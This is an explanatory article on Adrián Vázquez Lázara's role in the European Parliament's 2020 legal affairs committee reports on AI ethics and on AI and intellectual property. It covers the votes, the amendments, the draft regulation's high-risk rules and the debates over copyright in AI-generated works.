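# Adrián Vázquez Lázara and the European Parliament's 2020 reports on AI ethics and intellectual property

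## What were the two reports, and what was Vázquez Lázara's position?

On 1 October 2020 the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) adopted two reports, one on the ethics of artificial intelligence and one on AI and intellectual property. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, was rapporteur for the ethics report, which meant he drafted it and negotiated its final wording. He also attached the full text of a draft regulation. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, was rapporteur for the intellectual property report. The full Parliament adopted both reports on 20 October, six months before the European Commission proposed the law that became the AI Act.

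Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish member who then sat in the same liberal group as Séjourné, chaired the committee. He wrote neither report, but he voted for the ethics report in committee and signed amendments to it. In later years he spoke in favour of EU rules on AI, paying considerable attention to Europe's competitiveness. There is little public record of what he thought about AI in 2020.

### How Parliament asks for a law it cannot propose

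Unlike members of most national parliaments, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) cannot introduce bills. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose EU legislation. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend the proposal and vote on it.

Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives Parliament a fairly weak way around this. When Parliament thinks the EU needs a law, it can ask the Commission to propose one. The request needs a majority of all seats, however many members turn up. In October 2020, Parliament had 705 seats, so a request needed 353 votes. The Commission may decline, but it must give Parliament its reasons.

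The ethics report was a request of this kind, called a legislative-initiative report. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) cites Article 225 and Rule 47 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure in its opening, and an annex contains the law that the committee wanted. The intellectual property report was an own-initiative report under Rule 54, which means that Parliament stated a position without formally requesting a law. The International Trademark Association (INTA) had sought some of its provisions and welcomed their inclusion, but INTA's *IP Rights and AI* (2020) still called the report non-binding. Strictly speaking, the ethics report did not bind the Commission either, since the Commission only had to give Parliament an answer.

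Journalists at the time used "own-initiative" for both legislative and non-legislative reports, which can make the coverage confusing. Petitjean's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* lists two "legislative" own-initiative reports and one non-legislative one. The extra legislative report, by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, covered civil liability for damage that AI causes. JURI adopted it on the same day as the other two.

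A political promise had meanwhile made Article 225 look stronger than its wording. Ursula von der Leyen addressed Parliament in Strasbourg on 16 July 2019, hours before MEPs voted on her appointment as Commission president. In *Opening Statement in the European Parliament Plenary Session*, von der Leyen (2019) supported a right of initiative for Parliament. When a majority of its members adopted a resolution requesting a legislative proposal, she said, "I commit to responding with a legislative act". She added that the response would fully respect proportionality, subsidiarity (the rule that the EU acts only where its member states cannot do the job well enough themselves) and the principles of better law-making.

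This commitment is looser than it sounds. The Commission cannot adopt a legislative act on its own, so von der Leyen can only have meant that it would propose one. Parliament's press office understood her that way in *Ursula von der Leyen presents her vision to MEPs*, which describes a commitment to "put forward a legislative proposal". Her wording did not oblige the Commission to use Parliament's draft, and the principles she listed left room to propose something narrower. Still, Maroš Šefčovič, her nominee for relations with the other institutions, repeated the commitment at his own hearing later in 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Commission will act when European Parliament asks it*. García del Blanco could therefore expect a legislative proposal in reply if he won 353 votes, but Séjourné could not, because his report contained no request under Article 225.

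### From the White Paper to the plenary

On 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a consultation document that proposed rules scaled to risk, with extra legal duties for AI whose sector and use carry a significant risk of harm. Both rapporteurs worked from this document. García del Blanco presented his draft regulation as a follow-up to it. In the resolution that grew out of Séjourné's report, as the European Parliament's *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020) summarises it, MEPs took note of the White Paper but stressed that the Commission had not addressed the protection of intellectual property in AI development.

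JURI published its drafts in the spring. Séjourné's appeared on 24 April and the committee discussed it on 12 May, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission must address intellectual property and AI*. The members debated ethics, liability and intellectual property together. Digital Watch's *AI features in European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee discussions*, drawing on reporting by Euractiv, lists the points of contention: a proposal for a new EU agency to oversee compliance with the ethical principles, definitions of AI terms that differed between drafts, and a proposal to place strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on those who deploy or use AI.

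Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that JURI's members filed their amendments to the intellectual property report on 27 May. They filed those to the ethics report on 29 May. Seven other committees, including foreign affairs, transport, employment and culture, delivered opinions on the ethics report, and three did so on intellectual property. Parltrack, an independent database of Parliament's proceedings, counts 1,489 amendments to the ethics texts and 312 to the intellectual property texts. Those totals include amendments to the other committees' opinions, so they are a better measure of how many MEPs wanted a say on AI than of how strongly JURI's own members contested the reports. The culture committee alone accounts for 88 of the first total and 70 of the second, all from April.

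A rapporteur deals with that many amendments by negotiating compromise amendments, each of which replaces several competing ones. The rapporteur negotiates these with the shadow rapporteurs, one from each of the other political groups, who follow the file and bargain on their group's behalf. Séjourné was the shadow rapporteur on the ethics report for the liberal group, Renew Europe. Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)* lists 142 amendments to the report under his name. Vázquez Lázara's group had therefore given the job of negotiating the ethics text to somebody else.

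JURI approved all the compromises on Monday 28 September and voted on the finished reports that Thursday. The Commission was already expected to propose legislation in early 2021. MEPs knew that the law they were asking for was coming, but its contents were still undecided.

### The votes

| Report | JURI, 1 October 2020 (for / against / abstaining) | Plenary, 20 October 2020 (for / against / abstaining) |
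|---|---|---|
| Ethics (García del Blanco) | 20 / 0 / 4 | 559 / 44 / 88 |
| Intellectual property (Séjourné) | 19 / 3 / 2 | 612 / 66 / 12 |

The committee totals come from the European Parliament's press release *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, which also gives the result for Voss's liability report as 23 to 0, with 1 abstention.

The ethics report also has a roll call, which records Vázquez Lázara voting in favour with three Renew colleagues, Séjourné, Karen Melchior and Liesje Schreinemacher. Nobody voted against. The 20 members in favour ranged from the nationalist right of the European Conservatives and Reformists to the Greens, and included both Voss and Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party, who agree on little in digital policy. Three members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group and Manon Aubry of the Left abstained. With support this broad,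 his vote shows that he accepted the compromise text, but not which parts of it he cared about.

For the intellectual property report, the press release gives vote totals but no names. Five of the 24 members who voted did not support the report, and how Vázquez Lázara voted is not established. A member of his own group wrote the report, so he probably did not oppose it, but that is a guess.

In plenary, the ethics report exceeded the threshold of 353 votes by more than 200, so Parliament had met von der Leyen's condition. Before the final vote, MEPs held roll calls on six amendments and on parts of Articles 4 and 10 of the draft regulation. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) records 88 abstentions on the final text, compared with 12 for Séjourné's resolution, which drew more votes both for and against.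 Some of that gap may be because the ethics report contained a full draft law, with individual articles that members could object to, while Séjourné's resolution stated a position.

### The chair and the rapporteurs

Vázquez Lázara belonged to Ciudadanos, a Spanish liberal party, and took his seat only after Brexit, when Parliament reallocated some British seats to other countries. JURI elected him chair by acclamation on 17 February 2020, little more than two weeks after the UK had left and two days before the White Paper. Marie Toussaint, a French Green, asked for more time to exchange views with him first, but the other members did not support her, according to Agence Europe's *Adrián Vázquez Lázara elected Chair of European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs* (2020).

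A committee chair has limited control over a report's text. The chair presides over meetings, puts amendments and reports to the vote and represents the committee to the rest of Parliament. This can affect the pace of a file and the tone of the debate. But the political groups' coordinators distribute reports among the groups, the rapporteur writes the draft, and the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs negotiate the compromises. The chair has one vote, like every other member, and has to table an amendment to change a report's wording, as Vázquez Lázara did on the ethics report.

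He changed parties before his second term and now sits for Spain's Partido Popular. In 2024 he moved to the European People's Party group, the centre-right group to which Voss belongs. His European Parliament profile, *Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA*, lists him as a vice-chair of the constitutional affairs committee and still an ordinary member of JURI.

Séjourné rose faster, leading the Renew Europe group, becoming France's foreign minister in January 2024, and joining the Commission that December as executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy. In 2020 he had complained about the Commission's silence on intellectual property. García del Blanco left Parliament in 2024, at the end of the term in which it adopted the AI Act.

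### What Vázquez Lázara has said about AI

He did not mention the subject in his statement on becoming chair, which the ALDE Party (2020) published. He spoke in general terms, saying that JURI would play a key role in shaping legislation and promising to work with all the groups with "respect, dialogue and moderation".

On the day of the committee vote, Vázquez Lázara's group, Renew Europe, issued a long statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, quoting Séjourné, Schreinemacher and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who chaired Parliament's new special committee on AI. It does not quote Vázquez Lázara, although all three reports had come out of the committee he chaired. In the statement, Renew strongly supported the ethics report's risk-based approach, and Tudorache argued that trustworthy AI and a thriving industry reinforce each other. Vázquez Lázara voted in line with this, and nothing suggests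 that he disagreed, but the statement gives the group's position and not his own account of his views.

He did hold formal roles on other AI files. Parltrack's *4 Shadow opinions of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA* includes JURI's opinion on the use of AI by police and courts in criminal matters, and the agriculture committee's opinions on the EU's data strategy and on AI for consumers. These were secondary roles, since another committee writes the main report.

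He made his fullest remarks at a forum he hosted in Parliament on the legal guarantees needed to apply the AI Act, held on 5 March 2024 according to Aquí Europa, the Spanish outlet that organised it. Parliament was about to adopt the Act, and he was still chair of JURI and a Renew member. According to the organisers' account in The Diplomat in Spain (2024), he described the Act as a pioneering framework with which Europe was setting world standards. He accepted that legislators would have to update it periodically as the technology advanced, but thought a solid starting point was crucial. He acknowledged that AI carries risks, spoke of its countless possibilities for human progress, and considered the agreement between the political groups a success. He said Europe had to act urgently to avoid falling behind in innovation and economic competitiveness.

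The account comes from the event's organisers and paraphrases him throughout, so his exact emphasis is uncertain. At the same event, Juan Fernando López Aguilar, the Socialist chair of the civil liberties committee, called for a ban on mass biometric recognition and for obligations on the technology giants, with dissuasive penalties if necessary. The published summary does not mention Vázquez Lázara proposing to ban any use of AI or restrict any company. He comes across as wanting rules early, partly to help Europe keep up.

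In February 2026, Vázquez Lázara was a shadow rapporteur on JURI's opinion on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a Commission proposal to simplify how the AI Act applies. That September he published an article on AI in a Spanish current-affairs outlet. According to the editors' summary in Agenda Pública's *Adrián Vázquez Lázara*, he took up a debate opened that month by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and connected it to concerns about employment, the concentration of power, global security and the erosion of attention. These themes are darker than those the organisers reported in 2024. But the article followed JURI's vote by nearly six years, during which AI had developed, so it is weak evidence of what he believed when he voted for García del Blanco's report.

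## What law did the ethics report ask for, and what did Vázquez Lázara try to change?

The ethics report asked for a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. García del Blanco's draft has 24 articles and an annex. It puts a few general duties on all AI and much heavier ones on high-risk AI. An authority in each country would have to check the high-risk systems. The amendments listed under Vázquez Lázara's name would have limited the law to high-risk AI and removed the proposed EU AI agency. The agency was removed, as several political groups had wanted, but the general duties stayed.

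The committee's version is hard to follow because many of its cross-references are wrong. Article 14, for instance, assigns a task to the authorities "referred to in Article 14". The version that the European Parliament (2020) adopted in plenary keeps the same article numbers and corrects most of these errors.

In a statement printed with the European Parliament's committee report, García del Blanco explained why he wanted a law. He began with Deckard, the bounty hunter in *Blade Runner*, who says that machines are either a benefit or a hazard, and that the beneficial ones are not his problem. García del Blanco thought public authorities, by contrast, had to secure the benefits of AI as well as guard against its hazards. To those who preferred to let the industry regulate itself, he replied that public institutions have aims beyond profit, such as preventing discrimination and protecting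 the environment. He also expected the rules to help European AI commercially by making people trust it.

The resolution also argues, more practically, that voluntary guidelines "cannot ensure that developers, deployers and users act fairly". A Commission expert group had published such guidelines in 2019. MEPs called them a good starting point, but argued that shared principles work only when they are written into law and someone is responsible for checking compliance. They partly accepted the usual objection that binding rules burden companies, especially small ones, and asked for a law that closed existing loopholes and avoided over-regulation.

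### Which AI the regulation covered

Article 2 applies the regulation to AI, robotics and "related technologies" developed, deployed or used in the EU, along with their software, algorithms and data. Article 4 defines three roles. A developer decides how a technology is developed. A deployer has a controlling or managing role in operating it or putting it on the market, and benefits from doing so. A user is anyone who uses it for purposes other than development or deployment. Under Article 3, the regulation applies if any part of the technology is developed, deployed or used in the EU, even if a company keeps its software or data on servers abroad.

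Article 5 requires all AI to comply with EU law and respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and other fundamental rights. This basic rule adds little, because AI companies already had to obey EU law. Article 17 might have mattered more, because it requires all AI to follow governance standards set by the national authorities, and requires developers and deployers to check the quality of outside data sources where feasible. The amount of work involved would have depended on the standards.

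### The high-risk test and its list

Under Article 14, a technology is high-risk if it carries a significant risk of harming people or society in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. A national authority decides this by looking at the technology's sector, its specific use and how severe the harm could be. The authority must also follow an "exhaustive and cumulative list" in the annex. The draft does not define "cumulative", but the natural reading is that both the sector and the use must appear there:

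- **Sectors:** education; employment; energy; transport; healthcare; finance, including banking and insurance; defence and security; and the public sector, which the annex spells out in brackets as asylum, migration, border controls, the courts and social security.
- **Uses:** recruitment; marking and assessing students; medical treatment; lending; trading, brokering and taxation; the allocation of public funds; public-sector decisions that significantly and directly affect people's rights and obligations; elections and political campaigns; traffic management and self-driving vehicles; autonomous military systems; producing and distributing energy; emissions control; waste management.

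Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. The software meets both conditions because its sector is employment and its use is recruitment. Article 4 counts a lost employment opportunity as harm, so an authority would find it difficult to dismiss the risk as insignificant. If a streaming service used the same software to recommend films, the service would have only the general duties, because neither entertainment nor recommendation is on the list.

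Software that scores the performance of existing staff would not be high-risk, because recruitment is the only use the annex lists under employment. Yet in the same resolution, MEPs noted that AI can monitor and evaluate workers, with consequences for their careers.

Waste management is a listed use, but no listed sector clearly covers it. A city's refuse service is ordinarily considered part of the public sector, but it falls under none of the public services that the annex names in brackets. The mismatch was probably an editing accident. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs says high-risk technologies based on artificial* reports that the September compromises added finance and insurance to the sectors and removed the environment. Waste management and emissions control stayed among the uses. Emissions control at a power station could still qualify under energy,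 but no sector would cover it at a cement works.

The annex's eight sectors also leave out political parties, and the bracketed list of public services omits electoral authorities. A party's software for targeting voters would therefore probably not count as high-risk, and Article 10, which forbids high-risk AI to interfere in elections, would not apply to it. The Commission could have added missing sectors to the annex through a delegated act, which is a rule the Commission adopts under powers given to it by a law, and which Parliament or the Council can block. A national authority could not have added a sector, because the list was exhaustive.

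### What high-risk AI would have to do

Article 7 requires "full human oversight at any time" and a way for people to regain full control, including by altering or halting the technology. This could mean that a recruiter must be able to review and overrule the software's CV rankings and switch the system off. Under a stricter reading, somebody would have to watch as the software ranked each CV, and it would save a recruiter very little time. The draft's recitals, which explain a law's purpose but do not create duties themselves, support the milder reading because they mention meaningful human review and being able to trigger a fail-safe shutdown.

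Under Article 8, on safety and transparency, the technology must be secure, reliable and accurate, have a fall-back plan, and indicate how likely unavoidable errors are. Its operations must be reproducible, which is hard for a system that keeps learning from new data. It must also be explainable enough for somebody to review how it works, and users must know that they are dealing with AI. Developers, deployers and users must document all this well enough for an authority to audit it.

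A job applicant may not count as a "user", since the employer is the one using the software. Elsewhere in the resolution, MEPs asked that applicants get written notice when AI is involved in recruitment and be told how to request a human review, but they did not put this into the draft regulation.

Under Article 9, high-risk AI must be unbiased and must not discriminate on a long list of grounds, including gender, pregnancy, age and criminal record. The list also includes education, which employers reasonably consider when they hire, so they would need the article's exception. It allows different treatment for a legitimate aim if the treatment is proportionate and no gentler alternative exists. The recitals give "objective requirements for holding a professional occupation" as an example. A hospital could therefore use software that requires a medical degree for a surgeon's job, but might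 struggle to justify favouring graduates of famous universities.

Article 11 would require the authorities to assess the environmental sustainability of any high-risk AI, even CV software, including its energy consumption, waste and carbon footprint.

Article 12 covers biometric identification at a distance, such as facial recognition in a street. Only public authorities may use it in public areas, and only for "substantial public interest purposes". They must disclose the use and keep it proportionate and limited in purpose, place and time. According to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament*, García del Blanco's draft dealt with such use in national emergencies and did not propose a ban. The final wording allows it in more situations. His explanatory statement still describes a strict framework for major emergencies, which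 fits the draft better.

Read literally, the draft might also have let a shop scan its customers' faces, although Article 12 was clearly meant to stop private companies from doing this. Article 12 belongs to the chapter that Article 6 limits to high-risk AI. The annex does not list biometric identification as a use, and a shop would not fall within any of the listed sectors.

Article 15 would require the national authority to check high-risk AI against Articles 6 to 12 and then keep monitoring it. The article does not say exactly when the first check must happen, but Agence Europe quotes the compromise text as demanding an "ex-ante assessment", meaning a check before use. High-risk AI that passed would be approved and receive a European certificate of ethical compliance under Article 16. Makers of other AI could apply for the certificate voluntarily, and the streaming service might do so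 if its customers cared about certification. MEPs also suggested that public bodies could refuse to buy high-risk AI without a certificate.

If the CV software then rejected somebody unlawfully, Article 13 would give that person a right to seek redress. The applicant could also complain to the national authority, which would have to carry out a compliance assessment under Article 18. The draft sets no fines and relies on authorities to find breaches and on people who were harmed to seek redress. It leaves the rules on liability for damage mostly to other laws.

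### The amendments under Vázquez Lázara's name

Parltrack's *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)* is the most detailed record of what he supported in 2020, but it is weaker evidence of which ideas were his own. Several MEPs can sign the same amendment, and Parltrack also lists many of these under Séjourné, beginning with amendment 10. Séjourné was negotiating the file for Renew, so Vázquez Lázara may well have signed a package that others had prepared.

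The most ambitious amendment, number 488, rewrote Article 2 so that the regulation would apply only to high-risk AI. Both the sector and the way the AI was used would have to carry significant risks. Amendment 73 narrowed the resolution in the same way. García del Blanco's draft, as quoted in Statewatch's *European Parliament draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework*, called for all AI to "allow the retrieval of human control at any time". The amendment limited this requirement to high-risk AI. Others also wanted a narrower text. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* shows the centre-right's Voss inserting "high-risk" into several passages.

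The compromise gave them much of what they wanted. Article 2 still covers all AI, but Article 6 limits the duties in Articles 7 to 12 to high-risk AI. The title of that chapter, "Obligations for high-risk technologies", matches amendment 530. Amendment 488 would have exempted the film recommender from every duty in the regulation. Under the adopted text, it must comply with Article 5 and the governance standards, and a viewer who suspects a breach can report it to the national authority. These requirements are still small compared with the duties that apply only to high-risk AI.

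The amendments also called for an exhaustive list of high-risk technologies, which the Commission would draw up and review as often as every six months. The adopted text has an exhaustive list of sectors and uses instead, and leaves the Commission to compile a separate common list of technologies later. Amendment 391 gave healthcare, transport, energy and finance as examples of sectors for the law to cover. It did not mention employment, so our CV software would have been high-risk only if the Commission had added it. Parliament itself put recruitment in the annex.

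Under Amendment 632, national authorities would have checked whether high-risk AI complied with the law, but would not have decided which AI was high-risk. With a plain list, companies can look up whether they are covered, but a harmful new use stays unregulated until the Commission acts. Parliament's version has the same drawback, because authorities cannot go beyond the annex. It also gives companies less certainty, because an authority still has to assess the risk of whatever the annex lists.

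Several smaller amendments did better:

- **Presumption of compliance.** Amendment 401 reappears almost intact as Article 15(2). Once high-risk AI has passed its assessment, the software, algorithms and data it uses or produces count as compliant too. The authority can still reassess them on its own initiative or when a developer, deployer or user asks. This saves repeated checks, though it is a generous presumption for data that may change after approval.
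- **Redress.** Amendments 123 and 622 sought a right to redress against decisions by high-risk AI. Article 13 is wider in that it covers any injury or harm from developing, deploying or using such AI, not just decisions. It is also narrower, because it requires a breach of EU law and of the regulation's obligations, which the amendments did not mention.
- **The definition of AI.** Amendment 494 described AI as a system that displays intelligent behaviour and can be either pure software or part of a device. Article 4 does much the same, adapting a definition that the Commission had used in 2018.
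- **Guidelines.** The amendments wanted binding guidelines for the authorities' assessments and non-binding ones for companies. The adopted text provides for both.

Some of the amendments favoured those using AI, but numbers 161 to 163 warned about its use by governments, and their substance survives in the resolution. The resolution warns that AI in public decisions can lead to "mass surveillance, predictive policing and breaches of due process rights", and urges the utmost caution in justice and law enforcement. It says that where fundamental liberties are at stake, states should use such technology only with human review and thorough evidence that it is trustworthy. Amendment 161 had called the benefits of AI in public decisions unquestionable, while the final text says only that it has benefits.

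Amendment 452 proposed that public authorities assess the effect on fundamental rights before deploying high-risk AI that replaces their decisions. The adopted recital extends this to AI that supports their decisions, a much larger group. But no article of the draft regulation imposes the duty.

Parliament chose stronger rules on the environment and certification than the amendments proposed. Amendment 607 would have required high-risk AI to comply with existing environmental law and, where applicable, to try to reduce its footprint, while Article 11 requires an official environmental assessment. Amendment 236 proposed that the Commission explore a certificate that companies could request, while Article 16 requires the authorities to issue one whenever high-risk AI passes its assessment.

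### The dispute over a European agency

García del Blanco's draft proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence alongside the certificate, according to eucrim's *AI Reports Discussed in EP Committees*. The agency would have set "objective and harmonised criteria" for assessing high-risk AI, and national bodies would have carried out the assessments.

Several political groups questioned the proposed agency before anyone in JURI filed an amendment. According to Agence Europe, the European People's Party, Renew, Identity and Democracy and a group abbreviated as "RCE", presumably the European Conservatives and Reformists, did so at the committee's debate on 12 May 2020. García del Blanco said he was willing to reconsider only if the agency would add nothing useful, and did not want to drop it just to save money.

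The amendments under Vázquez Lázara's name followed 17 days later. Instead of calling for a new agency, they asked the Commission to consider whether a European body was necessary and whether an existing one could do the work. Amendment 221 suggested the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor or the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. But an MEP who joined him in signing amendment 67, which limited the ethical framework to high-risk AI, backed a different text that allowed for "an existing or new" agency, according to Parltrack.

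The adopted resolution names the same three bodies as examples, so the amendment very likely influenced the wording. But four groups were already sceptical of the agency, so Parliament might well have dropped it anyway. Article 20 of the adopted text assigns eight coordinating tasks to "the Commission and/or any relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" that the EU may designate. These include keeping risk assessments consistent, preparing guidelines and acting as a centre of expertise. Parliament thus kept most of the agency's work and left the Commission to decide who should do it.

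García del Blanco still argued for the agency in his explanatory statement, after the committee had removed it. He feared that national rules without a common benchmark could break up the single market, and he expected an agency to bring countries' legal and technical frameworks together. The adopted draft did leave room for such divisions. Spain's authority could certify a CV-screening tool that France's authority considered biased, and the draft has no article on whose decision would prevail or whether France would have to accept the Spanish certificate. The binding guidelines in Article 15 might have made such disagreements less common, but they could not have resolved them.

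## What did the intellectual property report propose, and what became of it?

The intellectual property report asked the Commission to clarify how patents, trade secrets and copyright apply to AI. Its most disputed passage was about works that an AI produces without a human author's creative choices. In April 2020 Séjourné proposed that copyright could protect some of them. By October Parliament doubted this, and in 2026 it opposed such protection. Five weeks after the plenary vote, the Commission took positions similar to Parliament's on several points, but it had probably reached them independently.

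### The gap in the Commission's plans

Séjourné was right that the White Paper had ignored intellectual property. In 2018 the Commission had written that "reflection will be needed" on how AI and intellectual property affect each other. The Belgian law professor Julien Cabay (2021) quoted that promise in a lecture, *Copyright Protection for AI Production*. Under it he listed the White Paper and two other Commission papers published the same day, with only an ellipsis for their contents on the subject.

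In his draft, Séjourné welcomed the White Paper and wrote that the Commission did "not seem" to have addressed the issue. According to Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2020/2015(INI)*, Breyer, the Greens' shadow rapporteur, wanted MEPs only to take note of the White Paper and to drop "seem". Both changes are in the official Dutch text of the resolution, the European Parliament's *Intellectuele-eigendomsrechten bij de ontwikkeling van technologieën op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2020).

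MEPs then asked for an impact assessment on protecting intellectual property as AI develops. They wanted the Commission to look at each sector and type of right separately, and to consider how much humans had contributed and where the data came from. They also wanted any new rules on AI to be a regulation rather than a directive, which would have left each country to write its own version.

### Patents, secrets and training data

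MEPs mostly restated existing patent law. Nobody can patent a mathematical method or a computer program as such, but either can be part of a technical invention that qualifies. For example, a new formula for predicting traffic would not be patentable on its own, but a system that uses the formula to control traffic lights might be, if the system is new and not obvious.

Séjourné wanted European start-ups to know about this opportunity. Applications to the European Patent Office for core AI technologies rose from 396 in 2010 to 1,264 in 2017, according to his draft, which barnoldlaw's *AI and IP frameworks in the EU* (2020) reproduces. MEPs were warier in the final text. They asked for a thorough assessment of the effects of such patents and feared that heavy patenting in transport could lead to a mass of lawsuits.

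A patent applicant must describe the invention fully, which is difficult when an AI system's reasoning is hard to follow. A company can avoid this requirement by keeping its methods as a trade secret, but then outsiders cannot check them. MEPs asked the Commission to study how to test products, perhaps module by module, without exposing a company's secrets to competitors.

Breyer wanted a much clearer rule. His amendment 73 would have given authorities access to the code and data they needed to enforce the new AI rules. It would also have given the public access for some high-risk systems, such as those that governments use on citizens. Intellectual property rights would not have limited either kind of access. The final text contains only a general statement that intellectual property protection must always be compatible with fundamental rights. This vagueness mattered because García del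 Blanco's regulation depended on authorities being able to audit high-risk AI.

For training data, MEPs relied on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, without the copyright holder's permission in certain cases. Article 3 covers scientific research, and Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved the right. MEPs wanted the Commission to judge AI's use of protected works under these existing rules and did not ask for a new exception or a new right to payment.

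MEPs did see a problem with enforcing those rules. If nobody can trace which works went into an AI system, the people who made them are unlikely to get paid. Amendment 119, listed by Parltrack, would have required developers, deployers and users to keep an auditable record of the data throughout a system's life. In the final text, MEPs said only that such records could help. Breyer was more concerned that developers would have too little data, and argued that more non-personal data was the best way to reduce bias. MEPs agreed that it was one of the best ways, as far as EU law allows it.

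### AI-assisted and AI-generated works

The resolution separates AI-assisted works, which a person makes using AI as a tool, from AI-generated works, which an AI produces autonomously. If AI is only a tool, existing law applies. AI-generated works raise new questions about who owns them, who invented them and who should be paid. In April, Séjourné had noted that the two were sometimes hard to tell apart. The final text stresses the importance of distinguishing them but contains no test for doing so.

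Cabay thought there was no clear line between AI-generated and AI-assisted works, and quoted an earlier scholar who described a continuum. He also thought many of the practical worries about AI-generated works might apply equally to AI-assisted ones.

MEPs refused to make AI a legal person, a status that could have allowed it to own rights itself. They feared that status would weaken the incentives for human creators. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that the refusal was a mistake. The resolution is less definite about inventorship, which it lists as an unsolved problem, and it never states that an inventor must be human.

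The April draft went furthest on copyright. EU law protects a work only if it is original, meaning that it reflects its author's personality, and Séjourné accepted that this could exclude AI-generated works. But he saw the law moving towards a more objective test, based more on the result than on how it was made. His example was *The Next Rembrandt*, a painting generated by AI from 346 digitised works by Rembrandt. He also worried that a musician who played an AI-generated piece might have no performer's rights, because he argued that those rights depend on there being copyright in the piece.

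Séjourné suggested giving the copyright to whoever "prepares and publishes a work lawfully", unless the designer of the technology had expressly reserved that use. In his explanatory statement, however, he proposed only to assess whether this was advisable.

Suppose a songwriter writes a song's words and melody, then uses AI to clean up the vocals and try out harmonies. Someone else types "a sad song about rain in Seville" into a music generator and publishes the result. The edited song is the easy case, because the songwriter has the copyright under both versions of the report.

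Under the April draft, the person who typed the prompt could also have held copyright, unless the generator's designer had reserved it. Under the final text, the prompted song probably has no copyright. MEPs wrote that autonomously produced works "might not be eligible for copyright protection", because originality is linked to a natural person. But they asked the Commission to support common EU rules if such works turned out to qualify.

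In that case, only a person or company that had lawfully created the song could own it. This is an odd condition for a work that, by definition, no person created. It is also unclear whether the owner would be the person who typed the prompt or the company that runs the generator. Copyright holders would also have to give permission for any of their material that was used, unless an exception applied. This requirement might be easy to meet if text and data mining counts as such an exception, but otherwise a company that trained its generator on millions of songs could hardly ever meet it.

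### The objections and what they changed

In amendment 101, Breyer argued that nobody should have copyright in what AI produces, because the idea of an "intellectual creation" is tied to the author's personality and AI therefore cannot be an author. He added that authors are often badly paid already, and that a new class of protected works would compete with theirs. Parliament followed his legal argument closely in the final text, but wrote that AI output "might not" be eligible, where he had written "shall not be eligible".

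Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, warned that AI creations could distort prices, reduce human creators' pay and concentrate the market in the hands of AI owners, according to Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*. He also wanted to keep rights in AI technology separate from rights in what it generates. MEPs adopted this separation and named pay and market concentration among the problems to solve.

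Emmanuel Maurel, the Left's shadow rapporteur, proposed amendment 106, which is listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2015(INI)*. It apparently removed only the designer's power to reserve the rights. It kept the idea that copyright could protect some AI-generated works. The final text does not include the designer's power. Maurel also wanted companies that receive public money for AI to offer easier access and affordable prices in return, but Parliament did not adopt this.

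The Hungarian conservative József Szájer asked for an assessment of whether AI-generated works deserved copyright and who would own it, according to Parltrack's *3 Amendments of József SZÁJER related to 2020/2015(INI)*. The final text's conditional wording is close to his request. Its condition on ownership retains Amendment 102's requirement that copyright holders give permission for AI content derived from their works.

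Parliament still firmly supported protecting "technical creations", such as a machine part that an AI has designed. It argued that this would encourage investment and give inventors more legal certainty. But a patent application has to name an inventor, and MEPs did not explain whom to name if an AI had made the invention.

Cabay doubted the investment argument in general. He thought someone should first show that creators of AI output need an extra incentive, and then ask whether intellectual property is the right one, since contracts already offer some protection. He also pointed out that copyright in AI output could hold back European AI, because developers might want to train new systems on that output. Other countries would not have to recognise the European rights. And since AI can produce endless variations at almost no cost, its owners might claim every possible way of expressing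 an idea.

### What followed, and what the report caused

The Commission published an action plan on intellectual property on 25 November 2020. Like Parliament, it distinguished works made with the help of AI from works created solely by AI. It held that AI systems "should not be treated as authors or inventors". It expected autonomous creations to remain mostly a matter for the future and found existing law broadly suitable, though with gaps.

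AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* lists aims shared by the resolution and the plan, including harmonised rules and balanced protection. Such broad aims are weak evidence that the resolution influenced the plan. The Commission based its view of existing law on a study by Christian Hartmann and four colleagues. They reviewed the case law and held two expert workshops, work that is very unlikely to have fitted into the five weeks after Parliament's vote.

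The study provides the test that Parliament's resolution lacks. According to its summary, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI and EU Intellectual Property Policy* (2020), AI-assisted output is a protected work if it expresses a human's creative choices. A person can make these choices while conceiving the work or while editing it at the end, even if AI dominates the stage in between. Our songwriter's song passes easily. The prompted song would probably fail, because a one-line prompt contains very few creative choices and nobody edited the result. It might well pass if somebody had spent a week rewriting the lyrics and rearranging the tune.

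Even if the prompted song failed the test, it would have some protection. Hartmann and colleagues concluded that the separate right in sound recordings requires no human creativity and would usually belong to the user of the AI. The user could probably stop others from copying the recording, but not from singing the same words and melody. This does not address Séjourné's worry about performers, whose rights differ from those of the recording's maker.

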